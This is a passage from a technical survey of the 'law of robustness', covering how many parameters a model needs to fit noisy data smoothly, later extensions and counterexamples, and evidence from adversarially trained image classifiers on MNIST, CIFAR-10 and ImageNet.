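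None of these bounds directly gives a model's robust accuracy on new inputs, and Bubeck and Sellke left that connection open. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) studies it using the Rademacher complexity of the error under attack. One of the paper's inequalities shows how much the error on training data and the error on new data can differ. If a function's mean squared error on the training data is R, an attacker with radius r can raise it to at most (√R + L·r)². For an exact fit with L = 2 and r = 0.1, the training error under attack is therefore at most 0.04, but if the labels are coin flips, the error on new inputs is at least 1 even without an attacker.

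## Which assumptions does the law of robustness need?

The law of robustness assumes that the labels are partly unpredictable, that the parameters are not enormous, and that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry. It also measures fit by squared error and robustness by the Lipschitz constant. Some of these conditions are essential, but later work has weakened or replaced others.

### Unpredictable labels

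Without label noise, a small model can be smooth and still fit the data exactly. For example, let the inputs be 60,000 points on the unit sphere in 784 dimensions, and let each label be the input's first coordinate. A linear function with 784 parameters fits every label exactly with a Lipschitz constant of 1, whereas √(nd/p) is 245. The law doesn't apply because it requires a squared error below the noise level, which is zero here.

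Labels on photographs may contain little true noise. Wu and colleagues cite an estimate that about 3.3% of the labels in the most-cited datasets are wrong. If these errors were random reversals between the classes −1 and +1, σ would be about 0.36, and the bound for an exact fit would be 36% of its value for coin-flip labels. Bubeck and Sellke suggest reading σ² more loosely as the difficult part of the task, such as the couple of percent of digits that good models misread. The theorem doesn't justify this reading, because a label can be hard to learn without being random. Bubeck and Sellke believe that versions of the law might hold without noise, but a proof would have to examine how learning algorithms behave, not just which functions a model can represent.

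The noise assumption also makes it possible to avoid the law by stopping training early. If training stops when the error reaches the noise level, the model has not fitted the random part of the labels, and the law sets no minimum size. Bubeck and Sellke cite experiments by Leslie Rice, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter as evidence that early stopping works in practice.

Another reason to stop early applies to models of any size. Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, studied labels that equal a smooth function of the input plus random noise. Without an attacker, fitting the noise exactly doesn't have to slow learning. The model can follow the smooth function almost everywhere and jump to the noisy labels only in tiny spikes at the training points. New inputs rarely land in those spikes.

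An attacker can move an input onto the worst spike within the perturbation radius. If the noise has variance 1 and one training point is within reach, this adds about 1 to the average squared error. With 100 points within reach, it adds about 7.7, the expected largest squared noise value among them. More training data can therefore make an exact fit less robust, which Peng and Yang call the curse of sample size. A model that fits the labels only loosely avoids this added error and can learn at the best possible rate.

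This effect depends on having training points within the attacker's reach, which is rare in high dimensions. Suppose 60,000 training points are spread evenly over a cube of side 1 and the attacker can change each coordinate by up to 0.1. In two dimensions, about 2,400 training points are within reach of a typical input. In ten dimensions, the average number within reach is 0.006.

### Parameters of moderate size

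The proof of the law treats a model with p parameters as a choice among roughly exp(p) functions. But a single parameter can select among far more functions if it can be astronomically large. Bubeck and Sellke describe a model that lists every function that might be needed and uses one parameter as the position in the list. When the parameter falls between two whole numbers, the model blends the functions at those two positions, so its output changes smoothly with the parameter.

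The construction divides the sphere into 2^d regions by the signs of the coordinates. It uses one function for each way of assigning −1 or +1 to the regions, 2^(2^d) in total, and smooths each function in thin strips where regions meet. If there are at most 2^d/100 random inputs, then with high probability at least three quarters of them lie outside the strips and share their region with no other input. At least one of the functions labels all of these inputs correctly.

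With 10¹² examples in 100 dimensions and p = 1, √(nd/p) is 10 million, but the functions in the list have Lipschitz constants of at most 100,000. To achieve this, the single parameter may need about 4 × 10²⁹ digits, which store the labels.

Bubeck and Sellke also wrote this model as a three-layer network. Its activation, the fixed nonlinear function that each hidden unit applies, is so complicated that they could not describe it explicitly. They left open whether ReLU networks allow a similar construction.

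Ordinary computers allow little use of this trick. A 32-bit parameter has at most 2³² values, so p such parameters can represent at most about exp(22p) functions. This lowers the bound on L by a factor of at most about 4.7.

The original conjecture for two-layer networks put no limit on the weights, and neither does Shmalo's July 2026 proof, which establishes the conjecture up to one logarithmic factor. The proof covers every continuous piecewise-linear activation, such as ReLU.

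The proof uses the kinks in the network's output. A ReLU unit is flat on one side of a hyperplane and sloped on the other, so the output bends along that hyperplane. Shmalo first merges units that bend along the same hyperplane. For example, two such units with slopes of 1,000,000 and −1,000,000 cancel, so both can be removed.

After merging, each unit bends along its own hyperplane. Most points on that hyperplane lie on none of the others, so near such a point all the other units are linear and the slope jumps by exactly the coefficient of the unit that bends. Slopes of a function with Lipschitz constant L lie between −L and L, so the coefficient is at most 2L in absolute value. If the two large units bend along slightly different hyperplanes, the output has a slope of about a million in the gap between them. Large weights are therefore either redundant or make the function steep, so a finite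 count of the smooth functions needs no limit on the original weights.

This argument fails for smooth activations. Two units with nearly equal thresholds can have weights of +1,000,000 and −1,000,000 and still have a smooth sum, because it approximates the derivative of the activation. Shmalo's result covers general activations only for very narrow networks, under conditions on the dimension and the number of examples. The conjecture is still open for wider networks with smooth activations, and the version without a logarithm is open even for most ReLU networks.

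In a small experiment with 192 random points in 24 dimensions, Shmalo trained ReLU networks with 24, 96 and 384 hidden units while penalizing steepness. The networks' measured Lipschitz constants were 5.5, 4.9 and 4.8. The conjectured bound scales as √(n/m), where n is the number of points and m is the number of hidden units, which gives 2.8, 1.4 and 0.7. The networks satisfied the bound, but the larger ones were only slightly smoother.

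### Inputs without isoperimetry

Bubeck and Sellke allowed mixtures of isoperimetric distributions, so the data can form separate clusters if there are enough examples relative to the number of clusters. Peter (2026) showed in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* that the examples need not be independent. The same rate holds when each input depends on the one before it, as long as this dependence fades quickly enough.

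Peter also weakened the isoperimetry assumption. Isoperimetry requires the probability that a smooth function is a distance t from its average to fall like exp(−t²). Peter requires it to fall only like exp(−t), which allows the function to be far from its average on many more inputs. The bound √(nd/p) still holds, but only for models whose parameter count, multiplied by a logarithmic factor, is at most 61 times the number of examples. Peter proved that some limit of this kind is unavoidable.

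For larger models, Bubeck and Sellke had noted a weaker bound of about n√d/p for a closely related class of distributions. With 60,000 examples in 784 dimensions, this bound reaches 1 at about 1.7 million parameters, compared with 47 million under isoperimetry. A smooth model then needs √d times as many parameters as examples, instead of d times as many.

Wu and colleagues prove a bound of about ε·√(n/p) without assuming isoperimetry, but it lacks the factor d. It holds for any distribution inside a ball of radius 1, provided the parameters are of moderate size. The bound is weaker than the two-layer conjecture by a factor of √d, because the conjecture is stated in terms of hidden units, each of which has about d parameters. Wu and colleagues nevertheless present it as confirming the conjecture for parameters of moderate size.

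Without isoperimetry, the law also gives only a weak bound for models that can fit the data. Wu and colleagues observed, and Peter proved with explicit constants, that fitting the labels ε below the noise level takes at least about n·ε² parameters, however steep the function. With that many parameters or more, the lower bound on L, ε·√(n/p), is at most about 1, ignoring logarithms. Under isoperimetry, the corresponding figure is √d, or 28 for 784 dimensions. Von Berg and colleagues point out that once L exceeds about 1, a standard inequality that ignores smoothness limits the function's fluctuations as well as the proof's smoothness-based one does, so a useful law has to assume something about the inputs.

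Wu and colleagues also proved that L is at least of order ε·n^(1/d) for every function that fits the noisy labels, regardless of its number of parameters. In a d-dimensional ball, the distance between neighbouring points shrinks to about n^(−1/d) as n grows, so a function that fits different noisy labels at neighbouring points has to be steep.

The table compares this bound with √(nd/p) for n = 60,000 and ε = 1, ignoring constants and logarithms. The last column gives the number of parameters at which the two are equal. Above that number, the bound that depends on crowding is larger, and adding parameters no longer lowers the minimum L.

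| Dimension d | n^(1/d) | Parameters at which the bounds are equal |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.0 | 66,000 |
| 40 | 1.3 | 1.4 million |
| 784 | 1.01 | 46 million |

Crowding therefore matters when data is plentiful and varies in few directions. In ten dimensions, a hundred times more data raises n^(1/d) from 3.0 to 4.8. In 784 dimensions, the bound is negligible for any realistic dataset. The constants in the proof weaken the bound further by dividing n^(1/d) by at least 768, so even in ten dimensions the proven bound exceeds 1 only with more than 10²⁹ examples.

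### Losses other than squared error

Engineers usually train classifiers with cross-entropy loss, which is −log q when the model gives the correct class a probability of q. Das, Batra and Srivastava (2024), in *A unified law of robustness for Bregman divergence losses*, extended the law to a family that includes both this loss and squared error. A Bregman divergence starts from a bowl-shaped function φ and measures how far φ(y) lies above the tangent to φ at the prediction ŷ:

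D(y, ŷ) = φ(y) − φ(ŷ) − φ′(ŷ)·(y − ŷ).

For φ(y) = y², this is (y − ŷ)². For predictions with several components, the last term uses the gradient of φ.

The original proof splits the error into noise and the model's distance from the average label for each input. This works for squared error because the average label is the best prediction. The same is true of every Bregman divergence, so Das and colleagues replaced the noise level with the expected loss of that prediction. If an annotator reverses 10% of the labels in a two-class task, the best prediction gives the true class a probability of 0.9. Its average cross-entropy is −0.9·ln 0.9 − 0.1·ln 0.1, or about 0.33. The law then applies to a model whose training loss is clearly below 0.33, and L measures how fast the model's predicted probabilities change with the input.

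With K classes, the bound is lower by a factor of K, which makes it very weak for a task with 1,000 classes. Peter reduced this factor to √K for squared error, and removed it when the noise does not depend on the input.

### Distance to the decision boundary

Some measures of smoothness have no trade-off with model size. Bubeck and Sellke point out that a function can fit every label while its average squared slope is exponentially small, because it can be flat almost everywhere and steep only in tiny regions. An attacker can exploit those regions if they are close to the input, so the average slope is a poor measure of robustness.

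Von Berg and colleagues call their replacement for L, the average distance to the nearest input with a different label, class stability. If a classifier's training error is at least ε below the best error in its family on new data, then under isoperimetry and mild conditions on the regions of the two classes, its class stability is at most about

(1/ε) · √(p/(nd)),

or a term of order 1/√d if that is larger. Here p is the logarithm of the number of classifiers in the family and is at least n. For 60,000 examples in 784 dimensions, √(p/(nd)) is about 0.04 at p = 60,000 and 0.36 at p = 6 million.

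This version doesn't require random labels, because the best error on new data can also be above zero when the family cannot express the true rule. But a richer family may have a lower best error, and then the training error cannot fall as far below it.

The theorem covers finite families. It is hard to extend to families with continuous parameters because a tiny change in a parameter can reverse every label. For example, if the sign of the score w·x decides the class, changing w from 0.001 to −0.001 reverses every label but hardly changes the score. For families with continuous parameters, von Berg and colleagues divide the average size of the score by its Lipschitz constant and prove a similar bound on that ratio. Rescaling the score leaves the ratio unchanged, and the ratio is never larger than the class stability.

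They tested how class stability changes with network size on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They trained fully connected networks with four or eight hidden layers and 128 to 2,048 units per layer, along with convolutional networks of width 128 to 1,024 on CIFAR-10. Each network trained until it classified at least 99% of the training images correctly. To estimate the distance to the decision boundary, they attacked each image with increasing radii until its predicted label changed.

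Class stability rose with width and then levelled off. On CIFAR-10, the ratio of score to Lipschitz constant followed the same pattern for the eight-layer fully connected networks, whose test accuracy was only about 50%. MNIST networks whose units jump between two values also became more stable with width, which suggests the law doesn't require smooth scores.

These results are consistent with the law but don't test its formula. The law sets only an upper limit on stability, so it doesn't predict that stability will rise. The eight-layer networks on CIFAR-10 had roughly 1 million to 36 million parameters, while nd is about 154 million if every pixel value counts as a dimension. Stability therefore began to level off well below that threshold. Von Berg and colleagues attribute this to the finite distance between the classes, which limits how stable an accurate classifier can be.

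They also trained four-layer networks on artificial Gaussian data in 784 dimensions. When the data were concentrated enough for isoperimetry to hold with a moderate constant, stability rose with width and levelled off as before. When the data were more widely spread, stability rose and fell irregularly and declined in the widest networks. These results fit the theory's reliance on isoperimetry, but they come from one simple task and five widths.

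### Distilling a large model into a small one

Distilling a large network into a small one does not avoid the law, because the law covers every setting of the small network's parameters. If no setting makes the small network both smooth and a close fit to the noisy labels, distillation cannot produce one that does.

The large network could still help by determining the small one's form, but the count for sparse networks limits this gain to a logarithmic factor. For example, an engineer might keep only the most useful million weights of a network with a billion. The natural logarithm of a billion is about 21, so the bound on L falls by a factor of at most about 4.6. A much larger gain would require an exponentially large original network.

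In 2024, Kumar, Luo and Sellke refined this count for pruned networks. Their effective parameter count includes the information that the choice of surviving weights carries about the training data. Similarly, in Shmalo's result for two-layer ReLU networks, the bound depends on the number of distinct kinks, so redundant units do not lower it.

A small distilled network can still be smooth if it doesn't reproduce the label noise. If the large network has learned the average label for each input, and a small network can represent that function, the small network can copy it without fitting the annotators' random mistakes. Its error on the original labels then stays near the noise level, where the law does not apply, as with early stopping.

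## Are enough parameters sufficient for robustness?

The law of robustness only sets a minimum model size. A model with far fewer than nd parameters cannot fit n noisy labels in d dimensions smoothly, but a larger model can still be steep. For example, adding a billion parameters that are all zero to a steep network does not change the function it computes. Bubeck and Sellke's bump function shows that a smooth fit exists at about nd parameters, but the law does not establish whether training will find one.

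*Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness* (Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli, 2023) analyzes the solutions that training finds for two simple kinds of model. One kind stays fragile at any size, while the other can become robust at about the size the law requires.

### Random features and neural tangent kernels

Both models turn an input x into a list of numbers called features, then output a weighted sum of them. Training adjusts the weights but not the features. If the model is large enough to fit any labels, gradient descent converges to the exact fit whose weights are closest to their starting values.

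A **random features model** has k features of the form φ(v·x), where v is a random vector and φ is an activation function. It is a two-layer network whose first layer keeps its random starting weights, so it has only k trainable parameters.

A **neural tangent kernel model** (NTK model) is the linear approximation of a network around its random starting weights. It behaves like the real network as long as training barely moves the weights. Each feature is the rate at which the network's output changes as one weight changes. For the first-layer weight that connects coordinate xⱼ to a hidden unit with weight vector w, this rate is xⱼ·φ′(w·x), up to sign. Each hidden unit contributes d parameters, one for each input coordinate. With 784 input coordinates and 1,000 hidden units, the NTK model has 784,000 parameters, while the random features model has 1,000.

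Bombari and colleagues measure fragility by sensitivity, which is the length of a new input z times the length of the output's gradient at z. Changing the input by 1% of its length moves the output by at most about 0.01 when the sensitivity is 1, but can move it by 0.3 when the sensitivity is 30, which is a lot if labels have a typical size of 1. Sensitivity describes typical new inputs, whereas the Lipschitz constant depends on the steepest point anywhere.

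### Why extra random features do not help

Bombari and colleagues proved that the sensitivity of a random features model is at least of order n^(1/6), however many features it has. The theorem requires noisy labels, more features than examples or dimensions, and fewer than about d^(3/2) examples.

The proof shows that fitting the noise makes the sensitivity at least proportional to the noise, to the input's length √d, and to how strongly the gradient at z responds to the training labels. This response depends on how the slopes of the features at z line up with the features of the training inputs, a quantity of about k√(n/d). The proof divides this quantity by the largest eigenvalue of a matrix that compares the training inputs with each other, which is about kn/d when n is at least d. The number of features k cancels, leaving √(d/n). Multiplying by √d gives a sensitivity of about d/√n, which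 is more than n^(1/6) as long as n is below d^(3/2).

With 100,000 examples in 10,000 dimensions, d/√n is about 32, ignoring constants, whether the model has a million features or a trillion. With a trillion features, the law's bound, √(nd/p), is only about 0.03, which is too small to rule anything out.

The theorem also requires that the slope of φ not average to zero over standard Gaussian values. Tanh meets this condition because it always rises, but φ(t) = t² fails it because its positive and negative slopes cancel. In experiments with 400 to 1,600 examples in 1,000 dimensions, the sensitivity with tanh levelled off as the model grew, while with t² it was much lower and kept falling. Bombari and colleagues saw a similar difference on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10.

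### When a neural tangent kernel model reaches the bound

For NTK models with an even activation, meaning φ(−t) = φ(t), Bombari and colleagues proved that the sensitivity is at most about √(nd/p), up to a logarithmic factor, once there are at least as many hidden units as examples. This upper bound matches the law's lower bound. It also supports the claim in the 2020 two-layer conjecture that some networks achieve this rate, although the conjecture concerns the Lipschitz constant rather than sensitivity.

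However, the theorem allows at most about d hidden units, and robustness requires more hidden units than examples. The theorem therefore guarantees robustness only when there are fewer examples than dimensions. For 784-pixel images of digits, that means a few hundred examples, far fewer than the 60,000 in MNIST.

The two theorems also don't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the activation, because the negative result excludes even activations and the positive one requires them. In the experiments, the sensitivity of NTK models with tanh also levelled off, at about ten times that of models with t². Bombari and colleagues suspect that the symmetry of the activation φ may be essential for robustness. Common activations such as ReLU and tanh are not even.

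Hou, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, reached a less favourable conclusion for ReLU networks when the dimension stays fixed and the number of examples grows. They measured the adversarial risk, which is the average over new inputs of the largest squared error that an attacker can cause within radius r, compared with the true value at the original input. If the true function has smoothness s, roughly the number of derivatives it has, the best achievable risk is of order

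r^(2·min(1, s)) + n^(−2s/(2s + d)).

The first term is unavoidable because the true function can vary within the radius. The second is the usual error from limited data. With d = 10, s = 5, a radius of 0.01 and a million examples, the terms are 0.0001 and 0.001, ignoring constants.

Hou and colleagues proved that very wide networks in the NTK regime achieve this rate if training stops early. If training continues until the network fits the noise exactly, the adversarial risk grows without limit as the amount of data increases. This is compatible with the positive result of Bombari and colleagues, where the dimension is large enough to keep the training inputs far apart. In a fixed dimension, the inputs get closer together as their number grows, so a network that fits the noise exactly must be steep.

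### When more parameters hurt adversarial training

All these models were trained on unaltered data. Hassani and Javanmard (2022), in *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, asked whether more parameters help when the model trains on attacked inputs. They used random features with a shifted ReLU activation to predict a label that is a linear function of a Gaussian input, plus noise. They derived an exact formula for the error on new inputs under attack when the numbers of parameters, examples and dimensions all grow in proportion. Simulations with 300 examples in 100 dimensions closely matched the formula.

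Without an attacker, the error in these simulations was lowest for the largest models. An attacker changes this:

- With three examples per dimension, no label noise and a radius of up to 0.5, the error under attack is lowest at a finite size, somewhat above one parameter per example. It then rises as the model grows.
- With a radius of 0.1 and at least 100 examples per dimension, the error can rise over the whole range of sizes, so the smallest model is the most robust.
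- With a radius of 1, the error rises to a peak and then falls, but the trained model always does worse than one that outputs zero for every input.

The last case is weaker evidence that extra parameters do harm than the results at small radii, because a radius of 1 is very large in this task. At that radius, an attacker can shift the output of the true linear rule by one standard deviation. If the noise has variance 0.5, even the true rule has an average squared error of about 2.6 under this attack, while always predicting zero gives 1.5.

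Hassani and Javanmard point out that their result doesn't contradict the law. The law applies only to models that fit the noise, and a small model can be robust without fitting it. The models in their analysis are also always smaller than the law requires. With 300 examples in 100 dimensions, the law requires nd = 30,000 parameters, or 100 per example. This ratio grows with the dimension, while in their analysis the number of parameters per example stays fixed.

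The harm may also be specific to this kind of model. *Concave Certificates* (2026) reports that making adversarially trained convolutional networks deeper and wider did not greatly increase the gap between training and test accuracy in experiments on 1,000 handwritten digits.

### Robustness on new inputs

A network can be robust around every training input and still fail around new ones. Adversarial training can bring robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images close to 100%, while robust accuracy on new images stays far lower. In *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) proved that robustness on new inputs can require far more parameters than robustness on the training inputs.

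A network of moderate size can be robust on its training data. Suppose training inputs from different classes are at least 2ε apart and the attacker's radius is less than ε/2. Then some ReLU network with nd parameters, up to logarithmic factors, classifies all n inputs correctly under every permitted change. This is about the size the law of robustness requires, although this network doesn't need a small Lipschitz constant.

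Robustness on new inputs can require a number of parameters exponential in the dimension d, even when a flat boundary separates the two classes of unaltered inputs. Li and colleagues place the data on a grid with, say, 10 positions along each of the first d − 1 axes. They give each grid point an arbitrary label and record it in the last coordinate, which is slightly above ½ for one class and slightly below ½ for the other.

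As in Prach and Lampert's task, an attacker can erase the coordinate that reveals the label, here by setting it to ½. A robust classifier still exists, because neighbouring grid points are 0.1 apart and a small change cannot turn one into another. However, it amounts to a lookup table with 10^(d−1) entries.

The lower bound comes from the VC dimension. If M parameters were enough for every labelling of the grid, a single network with about M³ parameters could reproduce any of those networks. Its VC dimension would be at least about 5% of the number of grid points, even if the classifiers misclassified a small share of them. A ReLU network's VC dimension is at most about the square of its size, so M⁶ must be at least about 10^(d−1). In 784 dimensions, M must therefore be at least about 10^130. The result applies to every family of models whose VC dimension grows at most polynomially with the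 number of parameters.

This proof concerns the worst labelling of the grid, and photographs are unlikely to have arbitrary labels at every point of a fine grid. If they did, no feasible amount of data would reveal all the labels, so examples would be lacking as well as parameters. Li and colleagues nevertheless conjecture that practical networks have low robust accuracy on new images because of a limit on what networks of practical size can express, not because of a fault in training methods.

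Real images probably vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels. For data on a smooth k-dimensional surface, Li and colleagues proved that the required network size is exponential in k, up to logarithmic factors, rather than in the number of pixels d. They cite an estimate of k ≈ 10 for MNIST. With k = 10, d = 784 and classes 0.1 apart, their lower bound is about 2 parameters, ignoring constants, which is too low to rule out any realistic network. Their upper bound is at least 10³⁰ parameters for an attacker who can move an image by up to a quarter of the distance between the classes. The theorems therefore do not settle how large a robust digit classifier has to be.

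### Does robust generalization change the law?

Wu and colleagues proved a bound of order n^(1/d) on the Lipschitz constant without assuming isoperimetry. More and colleagues proved that requiring a small error under attack on new inputs changes this bound by at most a constant factor.

The argument starts with a model whose training error is ε below the noise level σ². If the model's Lipschitz constant L is small, an attacker who can move each input by at most r can raise this error only slightly. The training error under attack is then still below the error on new inputs by at least ε − 2Lrσ − L²r². With σ = 1, ε = 0.5, L = 2 and r = 0.05, this gap is at least 0.29.

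A gap of this size requires a family of functions rich enough to match random signs. To measure that richness under attack, More and colleagues replace each function f with two others, whose values at x are the highest and lowest that f takes within distance r of x. Neither has a larger Lipschitz constant than f. The worst squared error under attack always occurs at one of these two values, so it is the larger of two ordinary squared errors. The attack can therefore at most double the Rademacher complexity of the squared error for the family of all functions with Lipschitz constant L, which leaves the order of the bound unchanged.

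Having enough parameters is another necessary condition for robustness, but it does not guarantee that a smooth model is robust on new inputs. The bump function, for example, is smooth but cannot classify new inputs.

More and colleagues also measured how smoothness changes with network size. They trained 100 convolutional networks, with about 25,000 to 2.4 million parameters, on 1,000 to 10,000 MNIST digits. They stopped training each network when its test loss had not improved for ten passes through the data, and estimated L as the steepest slope between any two training images. After dropping a few estimates of zero from the smallest networks, they found that the estimate grew roughly as n^0.16·p^0.03. With n fixed, the estimate rises by about 15% from the smallest network to the largest, whereas √(nd/p) falls by a factor of about 10.

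More and colleagues conclude that the results are closer to n^(1/d), which is n^0.1 for an effective dimension of 10. But the fit explains only 31% of the variation, and slopes between training images can miss the directions that an attacker would use. The experiment is also a weak test of √(nd/p), because with an effective dimension of 10, nd is at most 100,000, and most of the networks had more parameters than that. For those networks the law's bound is below 1, and a constant L doesn't violate it.

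### Parameters that only an efficient learner needs

The law of robustness applies to every learner, even one with unlimited time. *Overparameterization from Computational Constraints* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2022) shows that a learner with limited computation can need even more parameters. The paper counts parameters in bits and assumes that one-way functions exist.

In this task, pseudorandom generators stretch a short random seed into two long strings, P and Q. Suppose the seed has 1,000 bits, P has a million and Q has a billion. Each input contains a short message m in plain form and a second copy of m, encoded with an error-correcting code and masked with a section of Q. The input also specifies which sections of P and Q to use. The label is the parity of the bits of m at the positions where the section of P has a 1.

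A model needs P to classify unaltered inputs. An attacker can overwrite the plain copy of m, so a robust model also needs Q to unmask the other copy. A learner with unlimited time can search for the seed and store only that, but an efficient learner cannot find the seed and has to store the strings themselves.

| Goal | Parameters with unlimited time | Parameters for an efficient learner |
|---|---|---|
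| Accuracy on unaltered inputs | About 1,000 | About a million |
| Accuracy under attack | About 1,000 | About a billion |

These figures ignore constant and logarithmic factors. The proof for the efficient learner compares P with a truly random string. If P were random, a model that stored only half of P's bits could do little better than guess the labels. So an efficient learner that succeeded with such a small model on the pseudorandom P would give an efficient way to distinguish P from a random string, which contradicts the definition of a pseudorandom generator. The same argument applies to Q.

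Unlike the cryptographic tasks of Bubeck, Degwekar and their colleagues, this one allows efficient robust learning. With enough examples, Gaussian elimination recovers P, and the plain copies of m reveal Q. However, the learned model is about a million times larger than necessary. The labels contain no noise, so the law of robustness sets no minimum size here, and the limit on computation is the only reason for the extra parameters.

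Limiting the attacker's computation can have the opposite effect. In a second task, each input contains a signed copy of its label and another copy masked by a long secret string. Efficient attackers cannot forge a signature for the wrong label, so a model with a constant number of parameters can just check the signature. Attackers with unlimited time can forge one, so the model must use the masked copy, which requires storing about as many bits as the secret string contains. A suitable error-correcting code also lets the small model recover the right label after an efficient attack, whereas the main signature construction from 2019 sometimes gives no answer.

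Garg and colleagues suggest that limited computation may help explain why small networks are less accurate and less robust than large ones, even when a small network could represent a good classifier. They built both tasks to prove that such gaps can exist and left open whether any real task has one.

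## What did the law predict for image classifiers, and did larger ones bear it out?

In 2021 Bubeck and Sellke applied their law to real images, in a section of their paper that they labelled speculative. They compared the sizes of adversarially trained networks with nd, the number of parameters needed to fit n noisy examples in d dimensions smoothly. The numbers roughly agreed for handwritten digits. For ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the comparison suggested that robust classifiers might not exist yet simply because networks were about a hundred times too small.

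### The forecast for handwritten digits

Mądry and colleagues adversarially trained networks of several sizes on MNIST digits. The smallest networks had a robust accuracy of about 10%, no better than guessing among the ten digits. Robust accuracy jumped to about 90% at about 200,000 parameters and rose to about 95% at 3 million. From these measurements, Bubeck and Sellke concluded that a smooth model that fits the digits closely needs between 200,000 and 3 million parameters, or possibly more.

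Computing the law's prediction, nd, requires a value for d. A digit image has 784 pixels, but most ways of filling them in look nothing like a digit. Bubeck and Sellke hoped that the law would still hold if d stood for the effective dimension, the number of directions in which the data really vary. They cited two estimates of slightly more than 10 for MNIST and allowed a range from 15 to 150. With 60,000 images, nd is then between about 900,000 and 9 million, which they rounded to 10⁶ to 10⁷. The older rule of one parameter per example gives only 60,000, so the law came closer to the observed figure.

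The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The law's bound on the Lipschitz constant, √(nd/p), changes gradually with the number of parameters p. If d is 15, the bound is about 2.1 at 200,000 parameters and 1 at 900,000. A twofold difference in smoothness doesn't explain a sudden drop from 90% accuracy to guessing. The drop looks more like the result of a training method that fails outright on small networks.

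The law relates training error to the Lipschitz constant in the ℓ2 norm, but Mądry and colleagues measured accuracy on new images under ℓ∞ attacks. Bubeck and Sellke acknowledged both mismatches and assumed that a model with low robust error on new images also has low training error and a small Lipschitz constant.

### The forecast for ImageNet

Bubeck and Sellke described ImageNet as about 14 million images of roughly 200,000 numbers each. If every number counted as a dimension, nd would be 2.8 trillion. They guessed that the effective dimension was a couple of orders of magnitude smaller, and predicted that good robust models would need at least 10 to 100 billion parameters. Robustly trained networks at the time had 100 million to 1 billion.

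In a Twitter thread announcing the result, Bubeck (2021) gave only the upper figure, at least 100 billion parameters, which is about the scale of the language model GPT-3. He prefaced it with "if you squint hard enough" and called the interpretation of the law fairly speculative.

The forecast depends almost entirely on the guess about effective dimension. Bubeck and Sellke also cited an estimate of about 40 for ImageNet, but did not use it in their calculation. That estimate gives 14 million · 40 = 560 million parameters, a size that robustly trained networks had already reached, so the law would not have explained why there were no robust ImageNet classifiers. A forecast of 10 billion to 100 billion parameters requires an effective dimension between about 700 and 7,000.

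The number of images is also uncertain. The full ImageNet collection has about 14 million images, but researchers usually train and test robust classifiers on ImageNet-1K, a subset with about 1.28 million training images. The table shows nd for both.

| Assumed dimension d | nd for 14 million images | nd for 1.28 million images |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 560 million | 51 million |
| 700 | 9.8 billion | 900 million |
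| 7,000 | 98 billion | 9 billion |
| 200,000 | 2.8 trillion | 256 billion |

Even without the last row, the possible thresholds range from 51 million to 98 billion parameters, a factor of almost 2,000.

Bubeck and Sellke gave one reason why an estimate of 40 dimensions might be too low for their purpose. Isoperimetry depends on the size of the region the data occupy as well as its dimension. A function with a given Lipschitz constant can vary only r times as much on a sphere of radius r as on a sphere of radius 1, so a d-dimensional sphere of radius r behaves as if it had d/r² dimensions. If the images of each class lie in clusters with 40 dimensions and a radius of 0.1, the effective dimension is 4,000, and the forecast of 10 billion to 100 billion parameters holds again. But nobody has measured this radius for ImageNet well enough to settle the question.

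It is also unproven that the law holds with an effective dimension for photographs. Bubeck and Sellke can prove it for data spread over a curved surface whose curvature is positive and large enough everywhere, but there is no evidence that photographs form such a surface.

### What larger networks gained on CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 has the longest record of robust networks of different sizes. Unless stated otherwise, the scores below are for AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255.

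In 2020, Sven Gowal and colleagues adversarially trained several WideResNets, which are convolutional networks of varying depth and width. *RobustBench* lists a robust accuracy of 62.76% for a network with 36 million parameters that also trained on images from outside CIFAR-10. A network with 267 million parameters reached 65.87% with the outside images and 57.14% without them. Having about seven times as many parameters therefore added 3.1 percentage points, while the outside images added 8.7.

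Later teams replaced the outside images with synthetic ones that a generative model made to resemble those in CIFAR-10. The tables of Croce and colleagues repeatedly include the same two network sizes, so readers can compare the effect of size with the effect of data.

| Extra training images | 36 million parameters | 267 million parameters | Gain from size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside images, 2020 | 62.76% | 65.87% | 3.1 points |
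| 1 million synthetic, 2021 | 60.73% | 64.20% | 3.5 points |
| 100 million synthetic, 2021 | 63.38% | 66.10% | 2.7 points |
| 20 or 50 million synthetic from a better generator, 2023 | 67.31% | 70.69% | 3.4 points |

In the last row, the larger network was trained on 50 million synthetic images and the smaller one on 20 million, so part of that gain may come from the extra data.

In every comparison, the larger network, with seven times as many parameters, did better by about 3 points. Over the same years, that network improved by 13.6 points with no change in size, from 57.14% with only CIFAR-10 images to 70.69% with the best synthetic images. Better training methods contributed, but the main change was in the data.

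Bubeck and Sellke wrote that larger networks improve robustness far more than ordinary accuracy, and saw their law as an explanation. The 2023 networks fit this claim in percentage points, since the larger one gained 3.4 points under attack and only 0.8 on unaltered images. But robust accuracy has much more room to improve. The larger network made about 10% fewer errors under attack and about 11% fewer on unaltered images. Both networks were adversarially trained, so the comparison doesn't cover ordinary training, but it provides no evidence that extra parameters are especially important for robustness.

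Transformers, which let every part of an image influence every other part, show a similar pattern. Wu, Song and colleagues trained two transformers with 50 million synthetic images in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025). An epoch here is a fixed number of training images, about as many as CIFAR-10 contains.

| Parameters | Epochs | Robust accuracy |
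|---|---|---|
| 85 million | 2,000 | 71.31% |
| 85 million | 6,000 | 72.52% |
| 302 million | 2,000 | 72.17% |
| 302 million | 10,000 | 74.97% |

Making the network 3.6 times larger added 0.9 points, and training the smaller network three times as long added 1.2. The smaller transformer also beat the 267-million-parameter WideResNet, so the kind of network can matter more than its size.

The law is stated for the ℓ2 norm, and size has helped even less under that norm. At an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, the two transformers reached 85.86% and 86.06% after 6,000 epochs.

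### Two studies of scaling

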